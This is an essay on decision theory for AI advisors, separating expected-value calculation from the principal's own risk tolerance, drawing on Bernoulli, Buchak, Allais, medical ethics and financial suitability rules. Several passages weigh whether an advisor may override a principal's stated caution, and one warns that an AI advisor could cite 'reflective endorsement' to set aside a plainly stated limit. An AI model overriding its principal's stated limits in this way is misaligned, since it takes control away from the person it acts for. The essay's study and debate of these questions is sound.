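# Separating AI-Computed Expected Value from Human-Set Risk Tolerance

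## Expected value, risk attitudes and who supplies each

An AI advisor recommends options to a person or institution, called its principal, or chooses among them on the principal's behalf. Many of these choices involve risk, meaning that several outcomes are possible and people can only estimate beforehand how likely each one is. A good advisor can use such estimates to find the option with the best average outcome. The principal may still prefer a safer option with a worse average outcome, and someone then has to decide whether the advisor should go along with that preference. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisors face the same question with their patients and clients. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty in philosophy and economics, provides the terms for stating the question exactly.

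Suppose a principal with $100,000 is offered a bet on a fair coin. They gain $60,000 on heads and lose $40,000 on tails, so they end up with either $160,000 or $60,000. The expected value of accepting is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability: 0.5 × 160,000 + 0.5 × 60,000 = $110,000, which is $10,000 more than the principal has now. A risk-neutral advisor ranks options by expected value and ignores how widely the outcomes spread, so it recommends accepting.

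This calculation does not depend on who the principal is, which the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a flaw. In a 1738 Latin paper, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), he imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man could reasonably sell it for 9,000, but that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. If he was right about both men, no rule based only on the prize money can value the ticket for everyone.

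### When each extra dollar matters less

Bernoulli's remedy was to value outcomes by their utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to a particular person. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, so that a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the wealth. Over many small gains this makes utility the logarithm of wealth. One then averages utilities instead of sums of money. For an option with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

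EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

and expected utility theory holds that a rational person prefers whichever option has the highest EU.

For the coin bet, the average of the logarithms of 160,000 and 60,000 is about 11.49, which is less than the logarithm of 100,000, about 11.51, so the principal does better to refuse.

Utility units mean little by themselves, so economists convert the result back into money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that someone finds exactly as good as the gamble. Experimenters can find it by varying a sure payment until the subject switches from one option to the other. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent can be calculated by Bernoulli's method of multiplying the equally likely final fortunes together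 and taking the root. For the coin bet, it is the square root of 160,000 × 60,000, or about $97,980, which is less than the $100,000 the principal already has.

The risk premium is the gap between the expected value and the certainty equivalent. Davies and Satchell (2004), in *The Behavioural Components of Risk Aversion*, describe it as the sure amount a person would give up to avoid the risk. Here it is $110,000 − $97,980, or about $12,020. The bet pays the principal $10,000 on average, but they would need $12,020 to take on the risk, so they decline. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt showed in the 1960s that the premium depends, approximately, on the variance of the gamble and on how sharply the utility curve bends. Half the variance times the bend (for a logarithm, one divided by wealth) gives about $11,360 here. This is close to the actual premium, even though the approximation is meant for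 small gambles and this one puts 40% of the principal's wealth at stake.

The principal's answer should depend on their wealth. With logarithmic utility, someone with $120,000 is indifferent to the same bet, and anyone richer should take it. Bernoulli found the same pattern in insurance. A merchant expects 10,000 rubles for a cargo on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and the cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles against an expected loss of 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy the insurance if the rest of his fortune is below 5,043 rubles and go without if it is above, even though the risk of losing the cargo is the same in both cases.

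### When every dollar matters the same

People can refuse the same gamble for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys a second cup as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed cup only if the possible gain were very valuable. The same contrast holds for money, between a person who soon has enough of it and a miser who likes each dollar as much as the last.

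Expected utility theory can represent the miser's caution only through the curvature of the utility function. But a curve that bends enough to explain the refusal also implies that each extra dollar matters less to the miser than the last, which is false. Davies and Satchell ask, "Surely an attitude to risk involves somewhat more than diminishing marginal returns?"

The philosopher Lara Buchak gives the caution a place of its own. Her theory is called risk-weighted expected utility, and Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, builds it up from a second way of doing the ordinary sum. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best. The person is sure of getting at least the worst one. Everything above it is a series of bonuses, each of which arrives with some probability. Expected utility multiplies each bonus by the probability of getting it. Buchak's theory first passes that probability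 through a risk function r, which starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + … + r(pₙ) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

If r(p) = p, this reduces to expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious person has r(p) = p², which gives a bonus with a 50% chance a weight of only 25%. If the miser has this risk function and utility equals dollars, the coin bet is worth 60,000 + 0.25 × 100,000 = $85,000, because the miser is sure of at least $60,000 and has an even chance of $100,000 more. The risk premium is $25,000, and the miser refuses the bet. A person with r(p) = √p would value the same bet at about $130,700, which is above its expected value, and would pay to take it.

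The table below compares the three principals. The last column gives the chance of heads at which each would be indifferent between taking the coin bet and keeping the $100,000.

| Principal | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Break-even chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $110,000 | $0 | 40% |
| Logarithmic utility | $97,980 | $12,020 | 52% |
| Miser with r(p) = p squared | $85,000 | $25,000 | 63% |

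In Buchak's own example, a man can keep a dull job with utility 4 or join a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the job's. Its risk-weighted expected utility falls to 3.10 if r(p) = p² and rises to 4.88 if r(p) = √p.

Risk-weighted expected utility theory lets people shrink probabilities, but it still constrains their choices. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, points out that as long as r is strictly increasing, the theory always ranks one gamble above another if the first offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some. Caution therefore affects the ranking only when a gamble offers a better chance of reaching some levels and a worse chance of reaching others. Easwaran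 also notes that John Quiggin published the same formula in 1982 under the name "anticipated utility". Quiggin offered it as a description of how people choose, whereas Buchak defends it as an account of how they may rationally choose.

The distinction between valuing outcomes and weighing risks also applies to choices that don't involve money. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a patient who values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment costs the patient two years for certain. Another carries a 10% chance of costing eighteen, an expected loss of 1.8 years. The second treatment is better on average, yet choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable. With Buchak's squared function, the gamble is as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain. Thoma observes that expected utility theory can also accommodate this patient if the utility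 function includes the attitude to risk, but utility then no longer measures how much the patient values each year.

Where an advisor models the caution makes a practical difference once circumstances change. Suppose both reluctant principals inherit money and now have $1,000,000 each. The one with logarithmic utility now values the coin bet at roughly $8,760 more than declining it, and accepts. The miser still values it at $15,000 less than declining it, and refuses. An advisor that has seen each of them refuse once, at $100,000, cannot tell from those refusals which principal it is dealing with.

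### What a utility curve cannot represent

Two results count against the idea that a sufficiently bent utility curve can fit any cautious person's choices, even if we accept that the curve misdescribes how they feel about money.

Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that, for people who maximise expected utility, mild caution over small sums implies absurd caution over large ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, such a person who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. People with logarithmic utility avoid this result only because they would accept the small bet once they had more than $1,100. The miser refuses the small bet at every level of wealth but will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 once the possible gain exceeds $3,000, which is cautious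 but not absurd.

In the abstract of her talk for the Global Priorities Institute, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma notes that people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles. Expected utility theory rules out this inconsistency but does not determine which attitude needs adjusting. Programmers therefore cannot use the theory to decide whether to make an artificial agent risk-averse, or how much.

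The other result is older and more direct. The French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953. It concerns two separate choices, the first between L1 and L2 and the second between L3 and L4:

- L1: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing
- L2: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- L3: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- L4: $1 million for certain

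Most people prefer L1 to L2, and L4 to L3. No utility function produces both preferences. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set the utility of winning nothing at zero. Preferring L1 to L2 then requires that 0.1 × u($5 million) be greater than 0.11 × u($1 million). Preferring L4 to L3 requires that u($1 million) be greater than 0.89 × u($1 million) + 0.1 × u($5 million). Subtracting 0.89 × u($1 million) from both sides gives 0.11 × u($1 million) greater than 0.1 × u($5 million), which contradicts the first inequality.

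The conflict comes from an assumption called independence, which is that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. In both of Allais's choices, a person can swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The choices differ only in the remaining 89%, which yields nothing in one and $1 million in the other. People accept the swap when they would probably win nothing either way, and reject it when it would mean giving up a certain $1 million.

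Buchak's theory permits this. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and r(p) = p squared, L4 scores 1 against 0.9901 for L3, while L1 scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for L2. The result also depends on the utilities. A strict miser, for whom $5 million is five times as good as $1 million, would score L3 at 1.0201 and prefer it to L4. With this risk function, the usual pattern appears only if $5 million is between about 1.2 and 3 times as good as $1 million. Thoma also records a more basic doubt about whether the theory captures Allais's choices.

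The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to Allais's choices: give up expected utility theory, call the popular preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. On the last approach, ending up with nothing after passing over a sure million is worse than simply getting nothing, because it comes with regret, so the two choices no longer share the outcomes that made them inconsistent. The standard worry is that if outcomes can be redescribed freely, any set of preferences becomes consistent. An advisor that stores each principal's risk attitude as a utility curve over sums of money will get at least one of Allais's two choices wrong for most people, unless it has grounds for treating that choice as the principal's mistake.

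### Dividing the work between advisor and principal

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives an everyday example of why an assistant needs more than facts and values. Nate and Kate each want dinner. They agree that a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one, that they have about a 50% chance of getting a table there, and that the mediocre one will certainly seat them. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An AI assistant that knew only the probabilities and how much they valued each restaurant would have to send both to the same place, disappointing one of them.

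This suggests that the advisor should supply the probabilities and expected values, because it is good at estimating, and the principal should supply the risk tolerance. Risk tolerance is how much risk the principal is willing to accept, which expresses their attitude to risk in practical terms. Few people could write down a risk function, but most could say that they never want to lose more than $25,000 on one bet, and that statement alone rules out the coin bet. Banks turn such statements into formal limits.

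*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested almost exactly this arrangement. Participants wrote a prompt describing their risk preferences, and an AI agent used it to choose among lotteries for them. The researchers compared these agents with agents that worked from the participants' earlier choices.

For the division to work, the advisor has to report more than the expected value. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1, and another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a principal who is told only that number cannot apply a risk tolerance to it. Likewise, nobody could calculate the $97,980 or the $85,000 from the coin bet's average gain of $10,000 alone, because both figures depend on the separate outcomes and their probabilities.

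The problem is harder when the two inputs conflict. Suppose the miser has told the advisor to be careful, and the coin bet is offered while the miser is away. The advisor estimates that accepting has an expected value $10,000 higher than declining, but the miser's risk tolerance favours declining. Assigning each party an input does not settle which input should prevail. That depends on whether the principal's risk tolerance is more like their bank balance, a fact about them that the advisor has to work with, or their guess about the coin, which the advisor may correct if it knows better. The question is somewhat urgent because Mikaelson and colleagues find that newer language models mostly lean towards maximising expected value.

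Thoma distinguishes three views about which risk attitude an advisor should use when choosing on behalf of a principal, assuming they agree about the probabilities and about how good each outcome would be. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply the same views to AI systems. On the deferential view, the advisor should follow the principal's risk attitude if that is known, and otherwise its best guess after reasonable efforts to find out. On the required view, the advisor should apply one particular risk attitude, whatever the principal's is. On the permissive view, the advisor may apply any risk attitude that a rational person could have.

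A deferential advisor therefore declines the coin bet for the absent miser, and a permissive one may accept or decline. A required advisor accepts if the standard is risk neutrality, but declines if the standard is, for instance, the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

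## The case for deferring to the principal's risk attitude

The most detailed argument for the deferential view comes from medicine, where doctors often choose for patients without knowing the outcome. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, imagines a doctor who cannot tell which of two invented diseases a patient has. Caseopathy is severe and disabling, while examplitis is mostly harmless. The only treatment cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis and has unpleasant side effects in either case. Withholding the treatment is the gamble, because the patient may end up perfectly well or disabled. Giving it leads to the same middling result with either disease.

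The patient's risk attitude can change the answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the patient rates full health at 100, life with the side effects at 80 and untreated caseopathy at 0, and that the chance of caseopathy is 15%. Withholding the treatment is then worth 85 on average, compared with 80 for treating, so a risk-neutral doctor withholds it. A patient with Buchak's squared risk function gives the 85% chance of full health a weight of only about 72%, so withholding is worth about 72 to them and they want the treatment. The doctor and patient will disagree whenever the chance of caseopathy is between about 10.6% and 20%, even though they agree on the probabilities and on how good each outcome would be.

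### From outcomes to risks

Makins starts from the principle, fairly uncontroversial in medical ethics, that doctors should identify and describe the possible outcomes but defer to their patients about how good or bad those outcomes are. A pianist, for instance, may dread numb fingers more than a surgeon would expect.

One reason for this principle is autonomy, the right of people to make their own decisions where possible. Someone who has to decide for them can still respect that right by trying to reach the decision they would have made. This is why advance directives, in which people set out their wishes in case they later become unable to decide, carry legal weight even when the wishes seem unwise.

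The other reason is beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being. On what Makins calls the constitutive view, well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied. On the evidential view, people can want things that are bad for them, but they are usually the best judges of their own interests, so their preferences are good evidence of what would benefit them. A doctor who accepts either view should be guided by what the patient prefers.

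The next premise is that preferences between uncertain options depend on more than the outcomes and their probabilities. In the caseopathy example, a doctor who uses the patient's ratings of 100, 80 and 0 but simply averages them will not reach the patient's decision. If respecting autonomy means approximating that decision, the doctor has to use the patient's risk attitude too. Makins also sees no reason to treat preferences about risk differently from preferences about outcomes when judging well-being. If someone prefers safer options, this either makes safer options good for them or is evidence that they are. Anyone who defers to patients about outcomes for the sake of autonomy or well-being should therefore defer to them about risk.

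Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* compares two treatments, one with a certain loss of two years and one with a 10% chance of losing eighteen. By this argument, the doctor should give a cautious patient the first treatment, because the patient would rather lose 0.2 more years on average than risk losing eighteen.

Makins leaves open whether a doctor choosing for a patient should defer to a risk attitude that leads to choices like the ones Allais described, which many people consider irrational. Patients generally have the right to make irrational choices about their own care, but it does not follow that a doctor should make such choices for them.

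Following this argument would change what many doctors do. Makins cites several studies in which doctors' own risk attitudes affected their clinical decisions. *Comparing GPs’ risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients’* (Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou, 2018) reports a telephone survey of 1,568 French general practitioners, who were less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own. The patients might want that caution, but we can't tell from a survey of doctors alone. Laypeople do not seem to defer much either. Thoma reports a meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, who found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they then chose for those others.

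The law already gives patients' risk attitudes some weight. In its 2015 *Montgomery* ruling, the UK Supreme Court required doctors to tell patients about the risks that matter to them. According to *Ten years on*, a review of the cases since then, a doctor may take into account that a patient is willing to run a risk most people would consider serious. One example is a mother who values a vaginal birth so highly that she accepts the dangers to herself and her baby.

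### Is caution a means or an end?

Buchak rejects the assumption, made by the argument from well-being, that a preference about risk is the same kind of thing as a preference about outcomes. In her theory, the utilities capture everything a person ultimately wants, and the risk function describes only how they go about getting it. A cautious person believes that securing a fairly good outcome serves their aims better than having a chance at an excellent one. Makins compares caution, understood this way, to decision-making habits such as listing pros and cons or trusting one's gut, which nobody expects a doctor to imitate.

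Thoma supposes that the doctor gives the cautious patient the risky treatment and it goes well. This will happen nine times out of ten, and the patient will then live two years longer than they would have with the treatment they preferred. If the patient was cautious only as a means to living longer, the doctor has taken nothing they value from them. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask the same question about a financial advisor who makes a wild bet with a cautious client's savings and ends up slightly ahead of a safe investment. They note that the advisor might still have wronged the client, for instance by not asking for consent, but that is a separate complaint.

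The philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley think people can value chances in themselves. In their theory, a person attaches a value to a 10% chance of losing eighteen years as well as to the loss itself, and the chance can be more than a tenth as bad as the loss. A patient who feels this way wanted to avoid the danger itself, so the doctor who exposed them to it acted against their wishes even though the result was good.

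An example from Clatterbuck and colleagues makes this reading plausible. Pat and Matt supposedly hate waiting in airports equally and hate missing flights equally, but Pat arrives three hours early and Matt only one. It is hard to believe they differ only in strategy, since Pat seems to mind the waiting less when arriving early is safer.

Thoma works out which arguments for deference hold on each reading. If people value caution for its own sake, all of them hold. Preferences about chances then constitute or indicate what is good for a person, just as preferences about outcomes do, and overriding them disrespects the person's autonomy in the same way. A government that wants to stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life would also have to be neutral about their risk attitudes.

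If caution is only a means, the arguments from well-being fail, because only a person's ends constitute or indicate what is good for them. A doctor who accepts the patient's ends and pursues them with any reasonable risk attitude is pursuing the patient's good. Jacob Nebel and Buchak go further, in work that Thoma cites. They hold that when reasonable risk attitudes disagree about which of two gambles is better, it is indeterminate which is better for the patient, whatever the patient's own attitude.

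The remaining argument is that respecting people's autonomy perhaps means respecting how they choose to pursue their ends, as well as the ends themselves. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left one of two equally good heads of lettuce. This habit is a way of pursuing the shopper's ends, but a friend who brought home the lettuce on the right would not disrespect the shopper. If caution were an arbitrary habit like this, autonomy would give an advisor no reason to copy it.

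People do seem to care more about caution than about a habit like the shopper's. The shopper would presumably drop the habit if the left-hand lettuce cost twice as much, whereas the cautious patient gives up some life expectancy to avoid a gamble. Thoma does not claim that the two are alike, and considers how a risk attitude could be a mere means and still deserve respect. It might be a character trait important to someone's identity. Or, as Buchak and Dylan Murray have argued, it might resemble a resolution, in which a person settles how to weigh good and bad chances. But a resolution puts pressure on the person who made it, and it is unclear why it should bind anyone else. A cautious person may even be glad to have someone bolder act for them.

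If caution is only a means to other ends, the doctor *may* choose the risky treatment for the cautious patient, but it does not follow that the doctor *must*. An advisor who claims a duty to maximise expected value would need a separate argument that risk neutrality is the only acceptable attitude when choosing for others.

Uncertainty about which reading is right also favours deferring. Thoma points out that people may be cautious in both ways at once, and that the two would be hard to tell apart in practice. If the principal values safety for its own sake, the advisor should defer. If the principal's caution is a means and falls within reasonable bounds, the advisor may defer. Overriding the caution is therefore justified only if the advisor has guessed correctly that safety is not one of the principal's ends.

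### The attitude a person endorses

Some people dislike their own risk attitudes, and Makins thinks doctors should not copy these. He imagines one patient who always plays safe with their health and regrets it, because they know they will never take the risks that certain benefits require. Another is a habitual gambler who keeps choosing the riskier treatment, considers this foolhardy and wishes they had different preferences. A doctor who copied either attitude would make choices that the patient considers bad. Makins therefore revises the principle so that doctors defer to the risk attitude a patient endorses on reflection, which may differ from the one the patient usually acts on.

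Makins argues that autonomy and beneficence both support this change. Philosophers such as Gerald Dworkin understand autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or try to change them, so autonomy takes more than acting on whichever desire is strongest at the moment. Satisfying a strong desire also doesn't always seem to improve well-being, as when a smoker who is trying to quit badly wants a cigarette. Defenders of the constitutive view reply that well-being depends on the desires people want to have. On the evidential view, a preference that someone has examined and kept is better evidence of their interests than an unexamined one.

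The refinement also offers a way around Buchak's objection. Even if caution is not itself a desire, people can have desires about it, and an advisor can satisfy or frustrate these like any others. But this helps only with principals who have such desires. It also conflates approving of one's own caution with wanting an advisor to share it. An investor who is content to be cautious may hire a bold fund manager precisely because they are cautious themselves. An advisor would learn more about how to act by asking how the principal wants it to choose than by asking whether they approve of their own caution.

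The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies alongside the article. Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Reconsidering risk attitudes*, doubt that doctors could reliably find out which risk attitudes their patients endorse. A patient may never have expressed a wish to be more cautious and may not feel comfortable doing so, and an unconscious patient cannot be asked. They also see no natural place to stop considering wishes about wishes, since someone who wishes to be bolder might also wish to be rid of that wish. And they consider the refined principle more paternalistic than Makins admits, because it treats a preference as autonomous only if the person has reflected on it, which is rare.

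The charge of paternalism seems too strong against Makins's own examples, because both patients know what they dislike about themselves and could say so. But there is a real danger that an AI advisor could use the refined principle to set aside a limit its principal has plainly stated, on the grounds that the principal does not really endorse it. To avoid this, an advisor could take people's stated attitudes at face value unless they disown them.

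Some evidence suggests that asking people about their risk tolerance is practical. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings*, a questionnaire study, found that patients, carers and staff could engage meaningfully with structured discussions of risk and make decisions on that basis. This answers only part of the practical objection, because discussing a risk is easier than having a considered view of one's own caution. Participants were also generally less tolerant of risk in health decisions than in financial ones, so an advisor cannot safely assume that an answer about one applies to the other.

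In *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk*, Wellesley and Tumilty (2023) worry most about deferring to risk attitudes in mental healthcare. Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, judge their own precautions excessive, much like Makins's over-cautious patient. Wellesley and Tumilty fear that a clinician who focuses on deference will be less curious about what patients want and why. They prefer a relational understanding of autonomy, which gives more importance to the relationships in which people form and express their preferences.

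Ghinea (2023), in *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?*, objects that Makins never defines well-being and overlooks the possibility that an objective measure of health could conflict with what patients prefer. Ghinea agrees that preferences should guide treatment, but does not want doctors to decide as if they were the patient. This objection applies to Makins's starting point, that doctors should defer to patients about outcomes. Someone who thinks health is objectively good for people, whatever they want, has grounds to resist that deference, and so need not accept Makins's extension of it to risks.

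In *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023), the surgeon Abeezar Sarela questions how often doctors make the kind of choice that Makins describes. Sarela points out that UK doctors must obtain consent before treating, so they usually decide which treatments to offer. They set out a range of lawful, clinically reasonable options and then discuss these with the patient. In the caseopathy example, the patient's risk attitude would then bear on whether the doctor should offer the treatment at a 15% chance of disease. An AI advisor that draws up a shortlist is in a similar position, since a principal cannot choose a safe option that the advisor has left out.

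### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two roles for an AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user, and its developers should design it to replicate the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good outcomes, and its developers set or tightly restrict its risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues connect the proxy role with the idea that risk attitudes matter in themselves, and the tool role with the idea that they matter only as a means.

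Other people treat a proxy's actions as the user's own, which gives the proxy a reason to defer that does not depend on well-being. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI, misrepresents that person if it takes far bigger chances than they would, even if every meeting goes well. Such a mismatch also affects responsibility, because users can accept a share of it for actions they recognise as the kind of thing they would do, but may disown actions that are much riskier or more timid.

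Users of tools get control by choosing between products whose track records they can compare. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of three model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, labelled conservative, moderate and aggressive. In a hypothetical history from 1970 to 2014, their largest losses were 14%, 32.3% and 44.4%. Experts decided what went into each portfolio, and none is all stocks or all bonds. The investor's risk attitude affects only the choice between the three.

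Many designs fall between these two. Developers could match an agent's risk attitude to its user's but stop it from adopting unreasonable attitudes, or give it a default attitude that the user can partly adjust.

Clatterbuck and colleagues count lawyers and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors or travel agents. This complicates applying Makins's argument to AI, because that argument is about doctors. Thoma suggests a way to reconcile the two views. The duty to defer may be stronger when the choice would ordinarily be the principal's own, particularly if the principal has left instructions. A doctor treating an unconscious patient who has written an advance directive is in this position, even if doctors are not usually representatives.

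The same AI system can also switch roles. It works as a tool when it lists restaurants for Kate, the cautious diner, and as her proxy when it books one for her. When the advisor had to decide on the coin bet while the miser was away, it was a proxy with an explicit instruction to be careful, so the case for deferring there is about as strong as it can be.

### The suitability rule in investment advice

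Investment advisors already have to defer to a client's risk tolerance, within limits. In the EU, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires firms to ask about a client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses before they recommend an investment or manage a portfolio. The recommendation has to suit both. The detailed regulation also requires that the client have enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks.

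A client's ability to bear losses is their risk capacity, the most risk they can take before they break their obligations or run out of money. If the coin bet were an investment, it would be unsuitable for a client who refuses to risk losing more than $25,000, however rich they are, because tails costs $40,000. It would also be unsuitable for an enthusiastic gambler who has $100,000 and owes $70,000 in tax next month, because tails would leave only $60,000 to pay it with. The client's willingness to take risk therefore sets the limit unless their risk capacity is lower.

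The rule applies to what the advisor recommends, and clients can still take risks on their own. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a financial advisor cannot stop a client from putting all their savings into crypto, but does not have to help.

US brokers have a similar duty under Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2019. A broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the retail customer's best interest, given the customer's investment profile. The profile includes risk tolerance, financial situation, liquidity needs and time horizon. It does not list the ability to bear losses as a separate item, so brokers have to work that out from the customer's finances.

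The EU nearly rewrote its version. A deal reached in December 2025 would have required advisors to consider both risk tolerance and the "ability to bear full or partial losses" (European Parliament, *EU strategy for retail investors*). The package included a directive amending MiFID II (Regulation Tomorrow, *Retail investment strategy*, 2025). On 12 November 2026 the Parliament approved simpler information documents for financial products but rejected the package's other law by 15 votes (Renew Europe, *Making investors out of Europeans*, 2026). Opponents saw too much bureaucracy and too little protection in it (Rhein-Zeitung, *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*, 2026). The existing MiFID II test, which also covers both risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses, therefore remains in force.

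The EU test also covers automated advice. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* define robo-advice as investment advice or portfolio management that a firm provides wholly or partly through an automated, client-facing system. An investment firm that lets an AI advisor recommend products to its clients must therefore match each recommendation to the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses.

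## The case for maximising expected value anyway

An advisor that declines the coin bet for the absent miser gives up $10,000 on average. People who think it should accept need a reason to override the miser's caution, and decision theorists have usually appealed to consistency.

### Coherence and sure losses

The usual argument is that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is open to a sure loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. They would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor, because the title is better and the pay only a little lower. For the same reason, they would rather be a full professor than an associate. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so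 after three swaps the academic has the original offer back and is $60 poorer.

An academic who foresaw this would stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson also describes a version that starts with the payment. If the academic won't pay $20 to keep the full professorship, the dean will offer the associate post and then, if they turn that down, the assistant post. The academic knows they would accept the assistant post, so they would take the associate post to avoid it. They would rather pay $20 to stay a full professor than take the associate post, so they pay for a contract they already had.

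The academic's preferences go round in a circle, which breaks one of the four conditions, or axioms, behind expected utility theory. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets them out roughly as follows:

- Completeness: for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
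- Continuity: if a person prefers A to B and B to C, they will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.
- Independence, which the popular answers to Allais violate: whatever two options have in common makes no difference to the choice between them.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility for some utility function. But the axioms do not determine which function, and they do not require maximising expected money. The principal with logarithmic utility satisfies all four and still turns down the coin bet. An argument that this principal should accept would have to show that each extra dollar ought to matter to them as much as the one before, and none of the axioms implies that.

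The miser is more vulnerable, because risk-weighted expected utility violates the independence axiom. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* describes the usual defence of that axiom, which is that anyone who violates it would have to act against their own preference in some series of choices. Allais's lotteries provide an example for a principal with r(p) = p squared and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The principal has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million outright, and otherwise chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million.

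Beforehand, the principal wants to take the million if the choice comes up, because that plan amounts to Allais's certain million, which they prefer to his riskier lottery. But if it does come up, they will gamble, because the gamble scores about 1.65 and the million only 1. Foreseeing this, they would pay $1,000 in advance to have someone remove the choice. They then end up with $999,000 whatever happens, when turning down the gamble would have given them a certain $1 million.

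The principal can avoid paying by making a plan and sticking to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. They decide in advance to take the million, and then take it. Gustafsson rejects this solution, holding that only the options still open should matter at each choice, whereas a resolute person follows an earlier plan even when they no longer prefer what it tells them to choose. Still, resolute choice may be easier with an AI advisor, since the principal can instruct it in advance to turn the gamble down.

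No such argument supports continuity. Suppose a principal will not accept any chance of bankruptcy, however small, for the sake of an ordinary gain. Bales shows that such a principal would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of bankruptcy and the same amount to remove a 0.01% risk. These payments may be unwise, but each one buys some extra safety, so the loss is not a sure one. A principal who sets an absolute limit on some risk may therefore be unreasonable, but Bales and Gustafsson do not show that the limit leads to a sure loss.

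### One bet or a hundred

The miser's position is harder to defend when bets are repeated. If the coin bet is split into 100 independent bets on fair coins, each of which wins $600 or loses $400, the average total gain is still $10,000. But the package loses money only if fewer than 40 coins land heads, which happens less than 2% of the time.

The miser refuses each small bet on its own, because taking it would lower the value of their position from $100,000 to $99,850. But they accept all 100 bets together, because the package raises that value to about $107,200. With r(p) = p squared, a gamble is worth the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse outcome. That worse outcome is a loss three times out of four for a single bet, but usually a gain for the package.

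| Number of small bets | Average gain | Chance of losing money | Worth to the miser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 50% | $99,850 |
| 8 | $800 | 36% | $100,014 |
| 25 | $2,500 | 11% | $101,097 |
| 100 | $10,000 | 1.8% | $107,183 |

An advisor that applied the miser's risk function to each bet separately would therefore turn down all 100, and the miser would miss out on a package they want. The miser would also refuse every bet if they decided on each one as it came. With one bet left and the other results known, they would refuse it. Knowing that, they would treat the second-to-last bet as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first. They can get the package only by committing to it, which is again resolute choice. If the miser can commit, an advisor should treat small repeated bets much as a risk-neutral person would, but a miser who can't commit misses out on the package and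 is also open to the sure loss in the Allais example.

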